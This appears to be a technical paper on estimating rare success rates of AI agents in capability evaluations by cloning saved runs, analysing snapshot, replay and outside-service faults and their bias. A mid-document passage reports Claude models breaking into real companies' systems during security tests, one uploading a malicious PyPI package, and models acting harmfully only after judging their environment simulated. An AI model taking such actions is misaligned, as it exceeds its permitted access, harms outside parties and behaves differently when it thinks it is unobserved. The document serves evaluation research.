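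A memory snapshot includes the internal state of every random-number generator in use, so all the clones of a run draw the same numbers until something reseeds their generators. Suppose the agent has started a program that searches for a software flaw by trying random inputs, with a 10% chance of finding it in the time left. Without reseeding, either all the clones of a run find the flaw or none do. With ten saved runs, there is a 35% chance that no clone finds it and the estimate is zero. With fixed levels, the shared numbers add noise to the estimate but no bias, because they are the ones the parent would have drawn.

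Duplicated random numbers bias the estimate when the clones use them to interact with a shared system. If 100 clones each generate a random user name and register it with the same server, they will all submit the same name. The server will accept the first registration and reject the rest, so the estimated success rate will be too low.

The evaluator can prevent both effects by reseeding the random number generators in each clone before the clone continues. If the task or the agent has fixed a generator's sequence, for instance in a script that always uses the seed 42, the clone should instead keep that seed and the current position in the sequence. Random values that a program has already drawn, such as passwords and keys, must also stay the same.

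### Replay with matching outputs

Replay needs no snapshot, but it takes longer for longer runs. When the replay is finished, the evaluator gives the clone the recorded context.

If the evaluator keeps only the replays in which every output matches the record, the environment they end in is a correct fresh draw given the parent's record, which is enough for an unbiased estimate if the levels and branch points depend only on that record. To see why, write eₜ and hₜ, as before, for the environment and the context at the start of turn t, and let aₜ be that turn's tool calls and oₜ₊₁ their output. The probability that a real run passes through these environments and leaves this record is

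P(e₀) × ∏ P(aₜ | hₜ) × ∏ P(eₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁ | eₜ, aₜ),

where each product runs over all the turns. The factors P(aₜ | hₜ) are the model's choices. They depend only on the context, which is part of the record, so they are the same for every sequence of environments that could have produced it. They therefore cancel when we calculate the probabilities of the environments given the record. The remaining factors are exactly the probability that a replay passes through the same environments and produces the recorded outputs. Discarding the replays that don't match thus leaves the environments in the right proportions. (If the harness also makes random changes to the context, such as writing a summary, those probabilities cancel in the same way.)

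The proof requires the replay to start from the same distribution of environments as a real run and to follow the same process. Timing is easy to get wrong. If the model took 30 seconds to write each message, a program that the agent started on turn 1 had been running for at least 24 minutes by turn 50. A replay that doesn't wait between actions might reach turn 50 in two minutes, with the program far behind where it was in the original run. The evaluator must reproduce the recorded waits, at least whenever something is running in the background.

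Exact matches are rare because ordinary commands print incidental details such as dates, process numbers, temporary folder names and running times. Suppose a test program reports its running time to a hundredth of a second and has a one in 20 chance of printing the same time again. If the agent ran the tests ten times, only about one replay in ten trillion will match on all ten of those lines.

The evaluator can make some of these details match. Setting the machine's clock to the recorded time before each action makes the dates agree. If the agent's commands create a temporary folder with a random name, software between the program and the operating system can supply the recorded name. As long as the name is independent of everything else in the environment, this has the same effect as repeating the replay until that name comes up by chance.

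The evaluator can also safely leave a detail out of the comparison if it adds no information, beyond the rest of the record, about anything that affects the run's success, and if the clone's environment never has to match it. A test's running time may qualify, unless it indicates whether the run is on a slow machine that will later miss a deadline. The name of a temporary folder does not qualify, because the next recorded command may use that name and would fail in a replay where the folder has a different one.

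### What happens when an evaluator ignores mismatches

If an evaluator replays the recorded actions without checking the outputs against the record, random steps may turn out differently than they did in the saved run. Suppose a download succeeds one time in five, and runs in which it fails never reach the level. Every saved run then has the downloaded tool. After an unchecked replay, only a fifth of the clones have it, although all their contexts show that the download succeeded. If success requires the tool and the clones cannot get it any other way, the estimate is five times too low.

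Ignoring mismatches can also produce an overestimate. Suppose the recorded run triggered a security program that blocks an intruder one time in ten, and the agent reached the level despite the block. Nine in ten replays will have no block, so their clones may find the rest of the task easier than their parent would have. However, a run that reaches a difficult level is more likely to have had good luck than bad, so underestimates will probably be more common.

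If a replayed command's output doesn't match the record, repeating only that command can give the clones the wrong mix of environments. Suppose half of all machines are fast and half are slow, and a test passes 90% of the time on a fast machine and 10% on a slow one. If the record shows that the test passed on the first attempt, there is a 90% chance that the parent's machine was fast. Restarting the replay from the beginning after each failed test gives the right result, because 90% of the replays that pass will be on fast machines. But if the evaluator keeps the same machine and repeats the test until it passes, half the clones will end up on slow machines. Repeating a command can also change the environment, for example by adding the same line to a file twice.

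The evaluator must also produce the planned number of clones for each saved run, however many replays that takes. Suppose half the saved runs have a value of 0.02 and their replays always match, while the other half have a value of 0.10 and their replays match one time in ten. The average value is 0.06. If the evaluator replays every run 100 times and pools the matches, the easily matched runs contribute ten times as many clones as the others, and the estimate falls to 0.027. Giving up on runs that are hard to match causes the same kind of error. The error could be serious in tests of dangerous tasks, where the runs closest to success may be the ones that interacted most with unpredictable programs.

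Replay also repeats every request the run made to outside services. In the grading-server example, it would submit the parent's fragments again. If the replay used a new account, the clone would then have exactly as many submissions left as its parent had, which no snapshot of the agent's machine could achieve. Replaying on the parent's account would instead use up submissions that the clone needs.

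## Outside services that cannot be saved or rewound

When an evaluator restarts a saved run, every outside service is in its present state, not the state it had at the save, as in Wu and colleagues' model of restored runs. This can cause three problems. The service may have changed while the run was in storage, it may still reflect what the parent run did after the save, and it must serve all the clones at once.

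### Changes while a run is in storage

If a run reaches the level on Monday, its clones need the web as it was on Monday, so calendar time is part of the state. If the rest of the stage takes until Thursday, a login may have expired or a shop may have sold out by the time the clones start. In a security test, a software company may have fixed the flaw that the parent found, so the clones fail where the parent could have succeeded. Clones may also succeed where the parent would have failed, for instance if somebody has since published instructions for exploiting the flaw.

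Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EverydayBench*, measured how quickly an agent's findings go out of date. Their 77 tasks include comparing products and planning trips, and they score each result partly by checking its claims against the live web pages the agent cited. When they scored the same results again, the average fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30. New runs started 30 days apart showed no systematic decline, so the scores fell because the information in the old results was out of date, not because the tasks had become harder.

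If an outside service changes after a run is saved, a clone of that run also starts with old information, although it can look things up again. An evaluator who checks for drift by starting new runs could miss this problem, because new runs gather new information.

Some clones will stop because of a change that a new run would not detect. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, gives the example of an agent told to update a record only if nobody has changed it in the meantime. If somebody edits the record while the run is in storage, a clone that follows its instructions will give up, whereas the parent would have made the update.

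The web can look quite stable over short periods. *PersonaTrail* (2026) repeated its tests on live websites three times, and the success rates had a standard deviation of at most 1.4 percentage points. That is small enough for comparing ordinary agents, but it is nearly 30 times the success rate in the grading-server example. A rare success may also depend on a single page, and a change to that page would barely affect an average over many tasks. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) lists geographic location and temporary server changes among the things that affect live tests, so a clone in another data centre may receive different pages from its parent even if it starts at once.

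If the evaluator makes a fixed number of clones of each run and follows one run's descendants to the end before starting the next run, the clones can start within minutes of the save.

### Effects that remain after a restart

The effects of anything the parent did before the branch point should remain. If the parent opened an account with a web shop, its clones need that account, and the shop keeps it without any help from the evaluator.

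If the parent run continues past the branch point, it can change outside services in ways that affect its clones. It may use its last submission or delete a file that the clones need. This can happen when the evaluator lets runs finish and finds the crossing in the logs afterward, or uses adaptive levels. With fixed levels, the evaluator can prevent it by stopping each run when it reaches the level, which is the safer choice for tasks with outside effects.

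Services often reject repeated requests, but this protection does not work well with restarted agents. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent transfer money through a simulated bank that rejected any transfer with a previously used reference number. They then restored the agent to just before the transfer. In all ten trials, the agent made the transfer again with a new reference number, and the bank accepted it. Without a restore, none of ten trials produced a duplicate transfer.

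Zheng and colleagues also tested approvals that an agent may use only once. A restored agent still had an approval it had already spent. Both attempts to reuse it succeeded when the service checked only that the approval was genuine, but the service rejected every attempt when it kept a list of spent approvals. Checking only that an approval is genuine is a security flaw, but it makes cloning easier because each clone can use the approval just as its parent could have.

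A clone that restarts later can also find out something the original run could not. Suppose the agent places an order and receives only a timeout. Wang points out that the order may or may not have gone through, and that the agent cannot work out which by reasoning. The original run has to decide immediately whether to order again, but a clone that starts six hours later can check the account. Delays in a service's records have the same effect. In one of the simulated services in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), a sent email takes 120 seconds to appear in the search results. An agent that searches at once may conclude that the email failed and send another, but a clone restarted an hour later will find the first one.

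### Clones that share a service

Clones can compete for anything the service has in limited supply, such as a particular user name, the last item in stock or the rest of a quota. The service can also act as a shared memory through which clones help each other. For example, one clone might get an answer on a public forum, and later clones might find it by searching.

Some safeguards against duplicates make this worse. Many services accept an idempotency key, a label that marks a request so that the service carries it out only once. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* proves that a sender can avoid duplicates by resending a request with the same key until the service confirms it, if the service returns the original result each time. But if the parent chose its key before the branch point, all its clones inherit that key. The service then carries out the first clone's request and returns the same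 result to the others. If that request placed an order, any clone that later changes the order changes it for all of them.

A service's operators may also react to so many similar requests. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) tested several online databases by creating large numbers of copies. One provider, Xata, disabled the researchers' access during the experiment, and another, TigerData, had undocumented limits that made requests fail. If this happened halfway through a stage, the remaining clones would all fail for a reason unrelated to the agent.

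A thousand ordinary runs can also exhaust a quota or attract attention. Splitting makes this problem worse because many clones share one account and reach the same late part of the task together.

### Which actions can be undone

Zhai and colleagues sort an agent's actions into four classes by whether they can be undone. They wanted to know how easily an agent can adapt when a user changes the request partway through, but the classes also indicate how many clones can take an action on a shared service.

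| Class | Definition | Example | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Changes nothing outside the agent | Fetching a web page | Any number of clones at once |
| Reversible | A second action undoes it exactly | Switching a setting on | One clone at a time, undoing its actions before the next starts |
| Compensable | A second action makes the result acceptable | Booking a ticket that can be cancelled for a fee | A few clones in turn, until the leftover changes matter |
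| Irreversible | Nothing undoes it at a reasonable cost | A settled payment | One clone, unless each has its own copy of the service |

"Idempotent" is usually used more broadly, for any action that has the same effect when repeated. Changing a password to a particular value is idempotent in this sense, so it is safe to replay, but it can still lock out another clone. Even fetching a page is harmless only if the service does not count requests.

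Undoing each clone's actions can quickly use up the resources that later clones need. Suppose an agent has to book a $200 ticket from an account with $300 in it, and cancelling costs $40. After the first clone books and the evaluator cancels, $260 is left. The balance falls to $220 after the second clone and $180 after the third, so the fourth cannot afford the ticket.

Zhai and colleagues also calculate the share of a task's tools that are idempotent or reversible, but this share is a poor guide to whether a run can be cloned. If 19 of 20 tools only read information and the other makes a payment, the share is 95%, but every successful run may need the payment.

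The position of the irreversible action relative to the level matters more. Suppose that to succeed, the agent must buy a software licence and then use it on its own machine. If the level comes before the purchase, each clone must buy a licence. If the level comes just after it, the purchase happens once and is part of every clone's history, which is correct as long as the licence works on several machines at once. With fixed levels, the evaluator can place the level after the purchase without biasing the estimate.

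PLANARIAN, the system by Guo and colleagues for returning agents to earlier states, can undo changes to a remote database that it cannot snapshot. It saves the old values of the affected rows before each change, then restores them in reverse order to go back. It blocks any request it cannot undo, and it does not let a second branch use the service unless the service itself supports branching. An evaluator who used it for splitting would have to apply the same restrictions to the original runs, or the clones would have fewer options than their parents. The method also assumes that nobody else is changing the data.

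### Branchable databases

Some databases can create branches, which are separate writable versions that share the data they have in common. If the outside service is mainly a database and its owner allows branching, each clone can have its own branch from the moment its parent reached the level. Each clone then starts with the data as they were at that moment and cannot see the other clones' changes.

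Columbia University's DAPLab tested database branching in March 2026, allowing two hours for each workload. One workload was a 1,000-step search that keeps adding branches to a growing tree. Neon, a hosted database, completed 33 steps before it reached its limit of 20 active branches. Dolt, another database, completed 170 before time ran out. Neon gives each branch its own computer, so it reads data quickly but is slow to create and switch branches. Dolt creates branches almost instantly, but its reads slow down as branches and changes accumulate.

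Splitting produces a wider and shallower tree than this search. Of Ang and colleagues' five workloads, the closest to splitting starts 1,000 branches from one state, makes 50 changes in each, runs a query and deletes the branch. Neon completed 348 of the branches, and Dolt did not finish. Two basic methods built into the PostgreSQL database finished, but they could run only one of the other four workloads.

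Gou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Git4Data*, have since shown that a thousand branches are practical. In their system, a branch copies only a list of the files that hold the data, so copying a 100 GB table takes 0.2 seconds. In one test, a thousand agents each created a branch of a database with about 47 million rows and did one step of work. They all finished within 400 seconds, or 600 seconds with ten times as much data. DoltDB, tested for comparison, did not finish the smaller test in two hours.

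The agents in this test still shared processors and disks, which Gou and colleagues identify as the new bottleneck. In splitting, clones can still interfere with one another through this shared hardware. If a thousand clones slow the database so much that commands time out, some clones will fail that would have succeeded alone, so the evaluator should run only as many at once as the hardware can handle.

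A branch contains only the stored data. Ang and colleagues note that some systems have to start a new database program and new connections for each branch. If the parent was halfway through a group of changes or was logged in, the clone may have to restart those changes or log in again. The branch may also have a new address, so the evaluator would have to redirect the clone's requests, because the clone's context contains the old address.

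### Remedies that replace the task

When evaluators cannot branch an outside service, they can change the task so that it no longer depends on that service. Splitting then gives an unbiased estimate of the success rate on the changed task, provided the change applies to every run from the beginning. If the change applies only to the clones, the result estimates the success rate on neither the original task nor the changed one. The same problem arises when an evaluator raises the sampling temperature at the level where runs are cloned.

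The success rate on the changed task is an upper bound for the original only if the change does not make the task harder. Removing a limit on submissions probably meets this condition, but removing internet access often doesn't.

**Cutting the connection** is the simplest option. It leaves the task unchanged only if the agent would never have used it. Otherwise the estimate is for an agent working offline, which may fail because it cannot look up a manual or download a tool.

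The evaluator also has to make sure that the connection is closed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests, because a misconfiguration had left the internet open. The models' instructions said they had no access. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public source of most Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. A snapshot of the test environment would not have included those machines.

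**Simulated services** are imitations that the evaluator runs. Each clone can have its own copy of the service, restored from a snapshot, but the resulting estimate applies to the simulated service rather than the real one. In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built six versions of each of three websites, using designs from different periods of the web's history, and gave agents the same tasks on every version. Agents that worked from screenshots were vulnerable to the design changes, and agents trained on a single version did not adapt well to others. An agent's success rate on an imitation may therefore be a poor guide to its success rate on the real site.

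A language model can also simulate the service. Anthropic did this when it investigated the incidents, restarting Claude from points in the recorded transcripts and having another copy of Claude write the results of its tool calls. Anthropic warns that these results cannot perfectly reproduce the original environment and may lead to unrepresentative behavior. Splitting would have a further problem if the original runs used the real service, because the clones would be using a simulated one instead.

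The agent's willingness to act may depend on whether it thinks the service is real. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. If a model is more likely to attack a simulated target, the simulation will tend to overestimate its success rate against a real one. An overestimate is the safer error for an upper bound, but if the simulated target has fewer weaknesses than the real one, that could easily outweigh this effect and make the estimate too low.

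With **recorded responses**, the evaluator stores the service's answers and returns them when a run makes the same request again, so the answers stay the same even if the service has changed. This works well for replaying the part of the run before the branch point, because the requests are already known and the service does not have to carry them out twice.

After the branch point, clones make requests that nobody has recorded. Even when a clone needs the same information as an earlier run, it may word the request differently, as Zheng and colleagues' agent did with its reference numbers. They propose using a language model to recognise requests with the same meaning, but have not yet tested the idea. If the evaluator returns an error for every unknown request, it estimates the success rate when only the pages seen by earlier runs are available. Nearly all of those runs failed, so the page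 that a rare success depends on may well be missing. Sending unknown requests to the live service avoids these errors but mixes old pages with new ones.

### Remedies that keep the real service

**Separate accounts** can preserve the original task, but each account must have the same history as the parent's. A matching replay through the new account can create this history. The new account's name and order numbers will differ from those in the clone's context, so the harness has to translate between them in both directions.

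Even then, the clones follow the right conditional distribution only if the service treats their accounts independently. A limit on requests from one network address, a shared stock of goods or a system that detects groups of suspicious accounts would make the clones dependent on each other again. Some services also restrict new accounts more tightly, so the clones' accounts may face limits that no longer apply to the parent's.

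**Running the clones one at a time** keeps them from competing at the same time, but each clone still leaves its effects behind for the next. This approach preserves the original task if the evaluator can undo those effects exactly and the service does not otherwise change. Both conditions are hard to meet because sequential runs take so long. A thousand one-hour runs would take almost six weeks, and scores in Huang and colleagues' test fell by more than seven percentage points in just 30 days.

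## How large the error is and which way it goes

Most errors in restoring a run change the average estimate only by changing how likely the clones' starting states are to lead to success. If the restored states at a level are, on average, twice as likely to lead to success as the states the runs actually reached, the average estimate doubles. The restore ratio is the average chance of success from the states at one level after restoring, divided by their average chance before restoring. If the levels are fixed in advance and the clones do not affect one another, the average estimate is off by a factor exactly equal to the product of all the levels' restore ratios.

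### The restore-ratio identity

Suppose there are m levels, the last of which is success, and let x be a possible state of a run. The identity uses three symbols for each level k:

- v_k(x) is the value of state x, the probability that a run continuing from x succeeds. At the last level, v_m is 1.
- g_k is the distribution of the states in which clones arrive at level k under the faulty procedure. It is unnormalised, meaning that its total is not 1 but the probability of reaching the level at all. Angeli and colleagues use distributions of this kind to analyse cloning.
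- R_k is the restoring step, which turns each saved state into the state where the clone really starts. The result may be random. A perfect restore leaves x as it was.

Symbols written side by side stand for a weighted sum. So g_k v_k is the sum of g_k(x) v_k(x) over all states x, and g_k R_k v_k is the same sum after replacing the value of each x with the average value of the states that restoring x produces. Anything that affects the run's future counts as part of x, including settings such as the temperature. The identity is

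average estimate / true success rate = ∏ (g_k R_k v_k) / (g_k v_k),

where the product runs over levels 1 to m − 1, because nobody restores a run after it has succeeded. Each factor is the restore ratio of one level. The proof is short:

1. The first stage starts from the real beginning of the task and involves no restoring. The states at level 1 are therefore correct, and g_1 v_1 is the true success rate.
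2. After a restore at level k, the clone continues under the ordinary rules. It can succeed only by reaching level k + 1 and succeeding from there, so g_k R_k v_k = g_{k+1} v_{k+1}.
3. The top of each fraction therefore equals the bottom of the next one, and they cancel. This leaves g_m v_m / g_1 v_1.
4. Since v_m is 1, g_m v_m is the total of g_m, which is the probability that a run succeeds if it goes through the restoring step at every level. This is also the average estimate.

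Step 4 holds because the clones are faithful copies of an imaginary agent whose run always goes through the faulty restore when it reaches a level. Splitting gives an unbiased estimate of that agent's success rate rather than the real agent's.

If the restored states are right on average at every level, each ratio is 1 and the two agents have the same success rate.

### A restore that refills the quota

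In the grading-server example, 1% of runs reach the level, half with one submission left and half with four. The distribution g_1 therefore gives each state a weight of 0.005, and g_1 v_1 = 0.005 × 0.02 + 0.005 × 0.0776 = 0.000488.

If the evaluator opens a new account for every clone, the quota resets to five, and each clone succeeds with probability 1 − 0.98⁵, or 0.0961, however many submissions its parent had left. The average value before restoring was 0.0488, so the restore ratio is 0.0961/0.0488, or 1.97. The estimate averages 0.00096, about one in 1,040, while the true rate is one in 2,050.

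The reset multiplies a clone's chance of success by 4.8 if its parent had one submission left, but only by 1.24 if the parent had four. The restore ratio therefore depends on the agent as well as the software. For a newer model that arrives with four submissions left in 90% of cases, the same reset gives a ratio of 1.34. Dividing the new model's estimate by 1.97, the ratio measured on the old model, would give a result about a third too low.

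The ratio also depends on earlier restores. Suppose a run reaches a second level when its program passes the agent's own tests, and it uses no submissions between the first level and the second. Resetting the quota again at the second level changes nothing, because every clone still has five submissions. The second ratio is therefore 1, and the estimate is still 1.97 times too high. Calculating the second ratio from uninterrupted runs would wrongly add another factor of 1.97, so the identity uses g_k, the states that the faulty procedure produces, instead of the states that real runs reach.

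A harness can avoid this fault for any limit it tracks itself. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes an evaluation method that branches conversations from snapshots of the tools' state, the simulated user's state and the running token counts. Such a snapshot cannot include a count kept on someone else's grading server.

### Clones that share one quota

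Suppose instead that the evaluator makes ten clones of each saved run and lets them all use the parent's account. At the moment of restoring, the account still has one or four submissions left, so the restore ratio is 1 and the identity seems to imply that the estimate is unbiased.

The identity does not apply, because step 2 of its proof assumes that each clone continues as a real run would. Here a clone's chance of success depends on whether its siblings have already used the submissions, so nobody can calculate it from the clone's own starting state. We have to count the successes of all ten clones together:

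- If the parent had one submission left, the ten clones make one submission between them, and the expected number of successes is 0.02.
- If the parent had four left, they make four, and the expected number is 0.08. It makes no difference which clone makes which submission.

The clones succeed at an average rate of 0.005, or 0.05 successes for every ten clones, when the rate should be 0.0488. The estimate averages 0.00005, or one in 20,000, about a tenth of the correct value.

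Glasserman and colleagues' estimator divides the number of successes by the number of clones that could have succeeded. This is correct only if each clone is a separate trial. Here the evaluator divides by ten, although the clones had only one or four submissions to share.

With several levels, clones of clones would also share the account. The evaluator would then have to analyze all the branches together, because what happens on one changes the chances on all the others.

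### How errors combine across levels

Restore ratios multiply across levels. If the evaluator clones runs at four levels, a ratio of 2 at each level makes the estimate 16 times too high, and a ratio of one half makes it 16 times too low. Small errors also compound. With a ratio of 0.9 at each of ten levels, the estimate is about 35% of the true rate.

With faithful restores, adding levels affects only the noise and the cost. With unfaithful ones, each extra level is another chance to go wrong.

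Errors in opposite directions can cancel. If restoring refills the quota but also permanently destroys the program in half the clones, the restore ratio is 1.97 × 0.5, or 0.98, and the estimate happens to look accurate. For the newer model, the same two faults give a ratio of 0.67.

Some evaluations of dangerous capabilities do not save runs. They start the agent at each milestone from a state the evaluator has prepared, which amounts to restoring every run that reaches the milestone to the same state. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalyse a 2024 evaluation of this kind in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*. Two Gemini models had failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones, and the evaluators reported an upper limit of less than one in 2,700 for the success rate.

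The first milestone starts where the task starts, so only the three prepared states could be unfaithful. If the agent were half as likely to complete a milestone from each prepared state as from the states it reaches by itself, the limit would have to be eight times higher, or about one in 340. Nobody has measured these ratios, but Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a finding by Højmark and colleagues that milestone estimates can understate the success rate of complete runs.

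### Why a few bad restores can dominate the estimate

Suppose the average value at a level is 0.0001 and 1% of restores go wrong. In one case, the evaluator's software occasionally loads the wrong disk image, left over from checking that the task was solvable, and the clone finds a finished solution on its machine. It is then certain to succeed. The average value after restoring is

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0101,

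so the estimate is about 101 times too high. In the other case, 1% of the restored machines fail to start and the evaluator counts those clones as failures. The average value is 0.99 × 0.0001, and the estimate falls by 1%.

In general, if a share ε of restores goes wrong regardless of the state saved, and the wrong states have average value w instead of v, the restore ratio is 1 − ε + εw/v. The ratio is never below 1 − ε, because w is at least 0, but it can be very large when v is tiny, because w can be as high as 1. The estimate can therefore be inflated most at the early levels, where success is still unlikely. At a late level with an average value of 0.1, the same 1% of wrong images would raise the estimate by only 9%.

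This asymmetry should reassure an evaluator who is worried about underestimates only if the condition "regardless of the state saved" holds. Suppose the average value of 0.0001 comes entirely from the one run in 1,000 that has opened a database connection, and that such a run succeeds with probability 0.1. If the snapshot loses open connections, 99.9% of the restores are perfect, but the estimate is always zero because the fault affects the only runs that could have succeeded.

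### Why "nearly the same" is not close enough

Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, seems a natural measure of how faithful a restore is, because a small distance means that few clones start in the wrong kind of state. In the three cases above, it compares with the error in the estimate as follows:

| Fault | Total variation distance | Average estimate |
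|---|---|---|
| 1% of clones find a finished solution | about 0.01 | 101 times too high |
| 1% of clones fail to start | 0.01 | 1% too low |
| The one run in 1,000 with a connection loses it | 0.001 | zero |

When successes are rare, a small total variation distance gives no useful limit on the relative error. The estimate is completely lost in the case with the smallest distance. A distance of δ can change the average value v by at most δ, as in Jiang's bound for approximate belief states, but the relative error can be as large as δ/v. To guarantee an error below 10% when v is 0.0001, the distance would have to be below 0.00001, which means fewer than one bad restore in 100,000. Establishing that by inspection would take about 300,000 restores without a fault.

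Other standard measures have the same weakness. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018) study the relative change in a rare event's probability when the model is altered slightly. The usual Cramér–Rao-type bound on this change, which they call "rather useless", grows as one over the square root of the probability. That is a factor of 100 for a probability of 0.0001 and 100,000 for 10⁻¹⁰, although the actual relative change is normally moderate.

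A better measure compares how common each kind of state is before and after restoring. Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, start from the point that relative errors usually matter more than absolute ones for rare events. They use the Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order α. The higher the order, the more weight it gives to places where one distribution is much larger than the other. Applied to restoring, their inequality says that for any α above 1,

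true average value ≤ (average value after restoring)^((α−1)/α) × D.

For each state, take the ratio of how common it is among real runs to how common it is among restored clones. D is the α-th root of the average of this ratio's α-th power over the restored clones, and it is at least 1. If the average value after restoring is 0.0001, the limit with α = 2 is at least 0.01, which is 100 times higher. With α = 10, the limit can be as low as 0.00025.

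As α goes to infinity, the inequality becomes simple. If every kind of state that real runs reach is at least half as common among the clones as among real runs, the true average value is at most twice the restored one. When 1% of clones fail to start, or find a finished solution, every real state is still 99% as common as it should be, so the true value is at most about 1% above the restored one. When connections are lost, a kind of state that real runs reach is missing from the clones, so D is infinite at every order and the estimate places no limit on the true value.

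Nobody can calculate D for a real machine because it has too many possible states. But an evaluator who needs an upper bound can still use the inequality to decide what to look for. Extra states that real runs never reach matter little unless they displace the real ones, while even a very rare state can matter if restoring always destroys it.

### Which faults push the estimate up or down

An agent usually needs progress and luck to reach a level, and it uses up resources on the way. A restore that refills those resources makes the estimate too high, and one that loses the progress or the lucky outcomes makes it too low. This explains the direction of the error for most of the faults in the table, but not for those in which clones help or hinder each other.

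| Fault | Effect on the clone | Likely error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A submission, turn or time limit starts again from full | It has more attempts than its parent had left | Too high |
| The context includes the results of other attempts | It avoids mistakes its parent might have made | Too high |
| Clones write to one shared memory | It can read what earlier clones found out | Too high |
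| A single-use approval works again | It can repeat an action its parent could not | Too high |
| Files remain from later in the parent's run | It starts with work its parent had not yet done | Usually too high |
| The evaluator picks branch points with hindsight | It starts from an unusually promising moment | Too high |
| Packages, running programs or connections are missing | It has lost some of its parent's progress | Too low |
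| The provider drops hidden reasoning | It must work things out again | Usually too low |
| A replay or router redraws a lucky outcome | It may lose the luck that got its parent to the level | Usually too low |
| Clones compete for a quota, a name or limited stock | It may find that a sibling got there first | Too low |
| A login expires or a security flaw disappears during storage | A route to success has closed | Too low |
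| A new summary replaces the parent's summary | It may know more or less than its parent | Either |
| The model notices a jump in the clock | It may become more cautious or recheck its work | Either |
| The temperature, reasoning effort or model version changes | It chooses different actions | Either |

These directions are mostly inferences from how each fault works. An expired login could conceivably help the agent, for example by forcing it to abandon a hopeless approach.

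The effect of extra information is one of the few that researchers have measured. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, restarts with hints based on feedback from failed attempts raised the share of tasks that GPT 5.6 Luna solved from 42.5% to 85.8%. Restarts from saved states without a hint raised it only to 49.6%. Restarts therefore solved about 75% of the initially failed tasks with the hint and about 12% without it. These are not success rates per clone, because each task could have up to seven restarts. An accidental leak would also probably help less than a hint written for the purpose. Still, the sixfold difference is large, given that such a leak leaves the machine's files untouched.

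Several recovery systems pass on such information by design. Guo and colleagues' PLANARIAN does not rewind the agent's context. The system described in *AgentRewind* (2026) does, but then adds a memory of earlier attempts. Both would probably inflate a splitting estimate.

Outside services can make the estimated success rate too high or too low. Among the restart faults that Ding and colleagues list, a used permission that becomes valid again gives the clone an extra chance to succeed, and a repeated payment may leave it without money it needs later.

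Losing a run's luck can make the estimate far too low, even when each test looks reasonable on its own. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which a hidden cause decides, at the start of a campaign of attempts, whether all of them will succeed. Suppose the cause is favourable one time in 100 and there are two milestones. An agent that passes the first is certain to pass the second, so the true success rate is 0.01. An evaluator who tests each milestone with a fresh agent measures 0.01 for each and multiplies them to get 0.0001. The restore ratio at the first milestone is 0.01, because starting afresh reduces the value of the state from 1 to 0.01.

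### Which direction endangers a claim of inability

When the claim is that an agent cannot do something, or almost never does, the dangerous faults are those that make the estimate too low. Some push the restore ratio below 1, and others make clones compete, which does not show up in the ratio. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that the agent in the grading-server example succeeds less than once in 10,000 runs. The claim is false, since the true rate is one in 2,050. But if ten clones share each account, the estimate averages one in 20,000, and the claim appears to hold by a factor of two.

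The opposite fault has a milder result. The agent does succeed less than once in 2,000 runs, but if each clone gets a fresh quota, the estimate averages one in 1,040 and the evaluator cannot support this true claim. The evaluator may spend money on unnecessary precautions or a better test, but nobody will wrongly conclude that the agent is safe. (If the evaluator wanted to show that the agent is capable of the task, the overestimate would be the dangerous error.)

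If the clones do not affect one another, an evaluator who knows that the product of the restore ratios is at least c can correct the upper confidence limit by dividing it by c. If the product is at least one half, a limit of one in 10,000 becomes one in 5,000. If the evaluator cannot rule out a product close to zero, the experiment gives no upper bound, however low the estimate. A product of at least 1 needs no correction, which is a reason to make restores deliberately generous.

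However, a restore ratio above 1 on average is not quite enough to protect a claim of inability. The typical restore also has to raise the clone's chances. Suppose that at an early level with an average value of 0.0001, one restore in 10,000 produces a state of certain success and all the others halve the clone's chances. The restore ratio is 1.5, so the estimate is too high on average. But if the evaluator makes 1,000 clones at that level, there is a 90% chance that none of them gets the lucky restore, and in those batches the estimate averages half the true rate.

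Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues avoid this problem by making a stronger assumption. For their upper bounds, they assume that an agent's chance of passing a milestone is never higher than its chance from the prepared state, whatever has happened to it before. They call this the transport assumption and say that their audit does not test it.

They need the stronger condition because their bounds cover a series of attempts by an agent that may learn or change its approach. Their results also depend heavily on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. In their reanalysis, the ten failures at each of four milestones are enough to show, with 97.5% confidence, that the chance of completing the task is at most 1%. That bound holds over 185 attempts at single milestones if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but over only ten if the agent keeps the milestones it has passed.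 A splitting estimate likewise applies to runs that start from the beginning, so it would be too low for an agent whose user can save its progress and try again.

### Why more clones do not help

Adding clones makes the estimate less noisy but does not change its average, because the number of clones does not appear in the restore-ratio identity. The average remains the success rate of the imaginary agent that goes through the faulty restore at every level.

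In the example with the refilled quota, 1,000 runs and 1,000 clones give an average estimate of 0.00096 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.00034 to 0.00158, which contains the true rate of 0.00049. With a hundred times as many runs and clones, the interval narrows to between 0.00090 and 0.00102, and the true rate is far outside it. The larger experiment makes the wrong estimate look much more certain, while the typical error, counting both noise and bias, falls only from 116% to 97% of the true rate.

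Physicists meet the same problem when their simulations divide time into steps. *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models* (2014) used 20,000 clones, enough to keep the splitting method's own noise and bias small, but the error from the time steps could still be much larger than either. Reducing it to about 0.1% required steps of about 0.000001, and with steps of 0.1 some of the estimated probabilities were far too low. Angeli and colleagues prove bounds on the random and systematic error of cloning, but these bounds apply to the process the computer simulates, which may not be the one the user intended.

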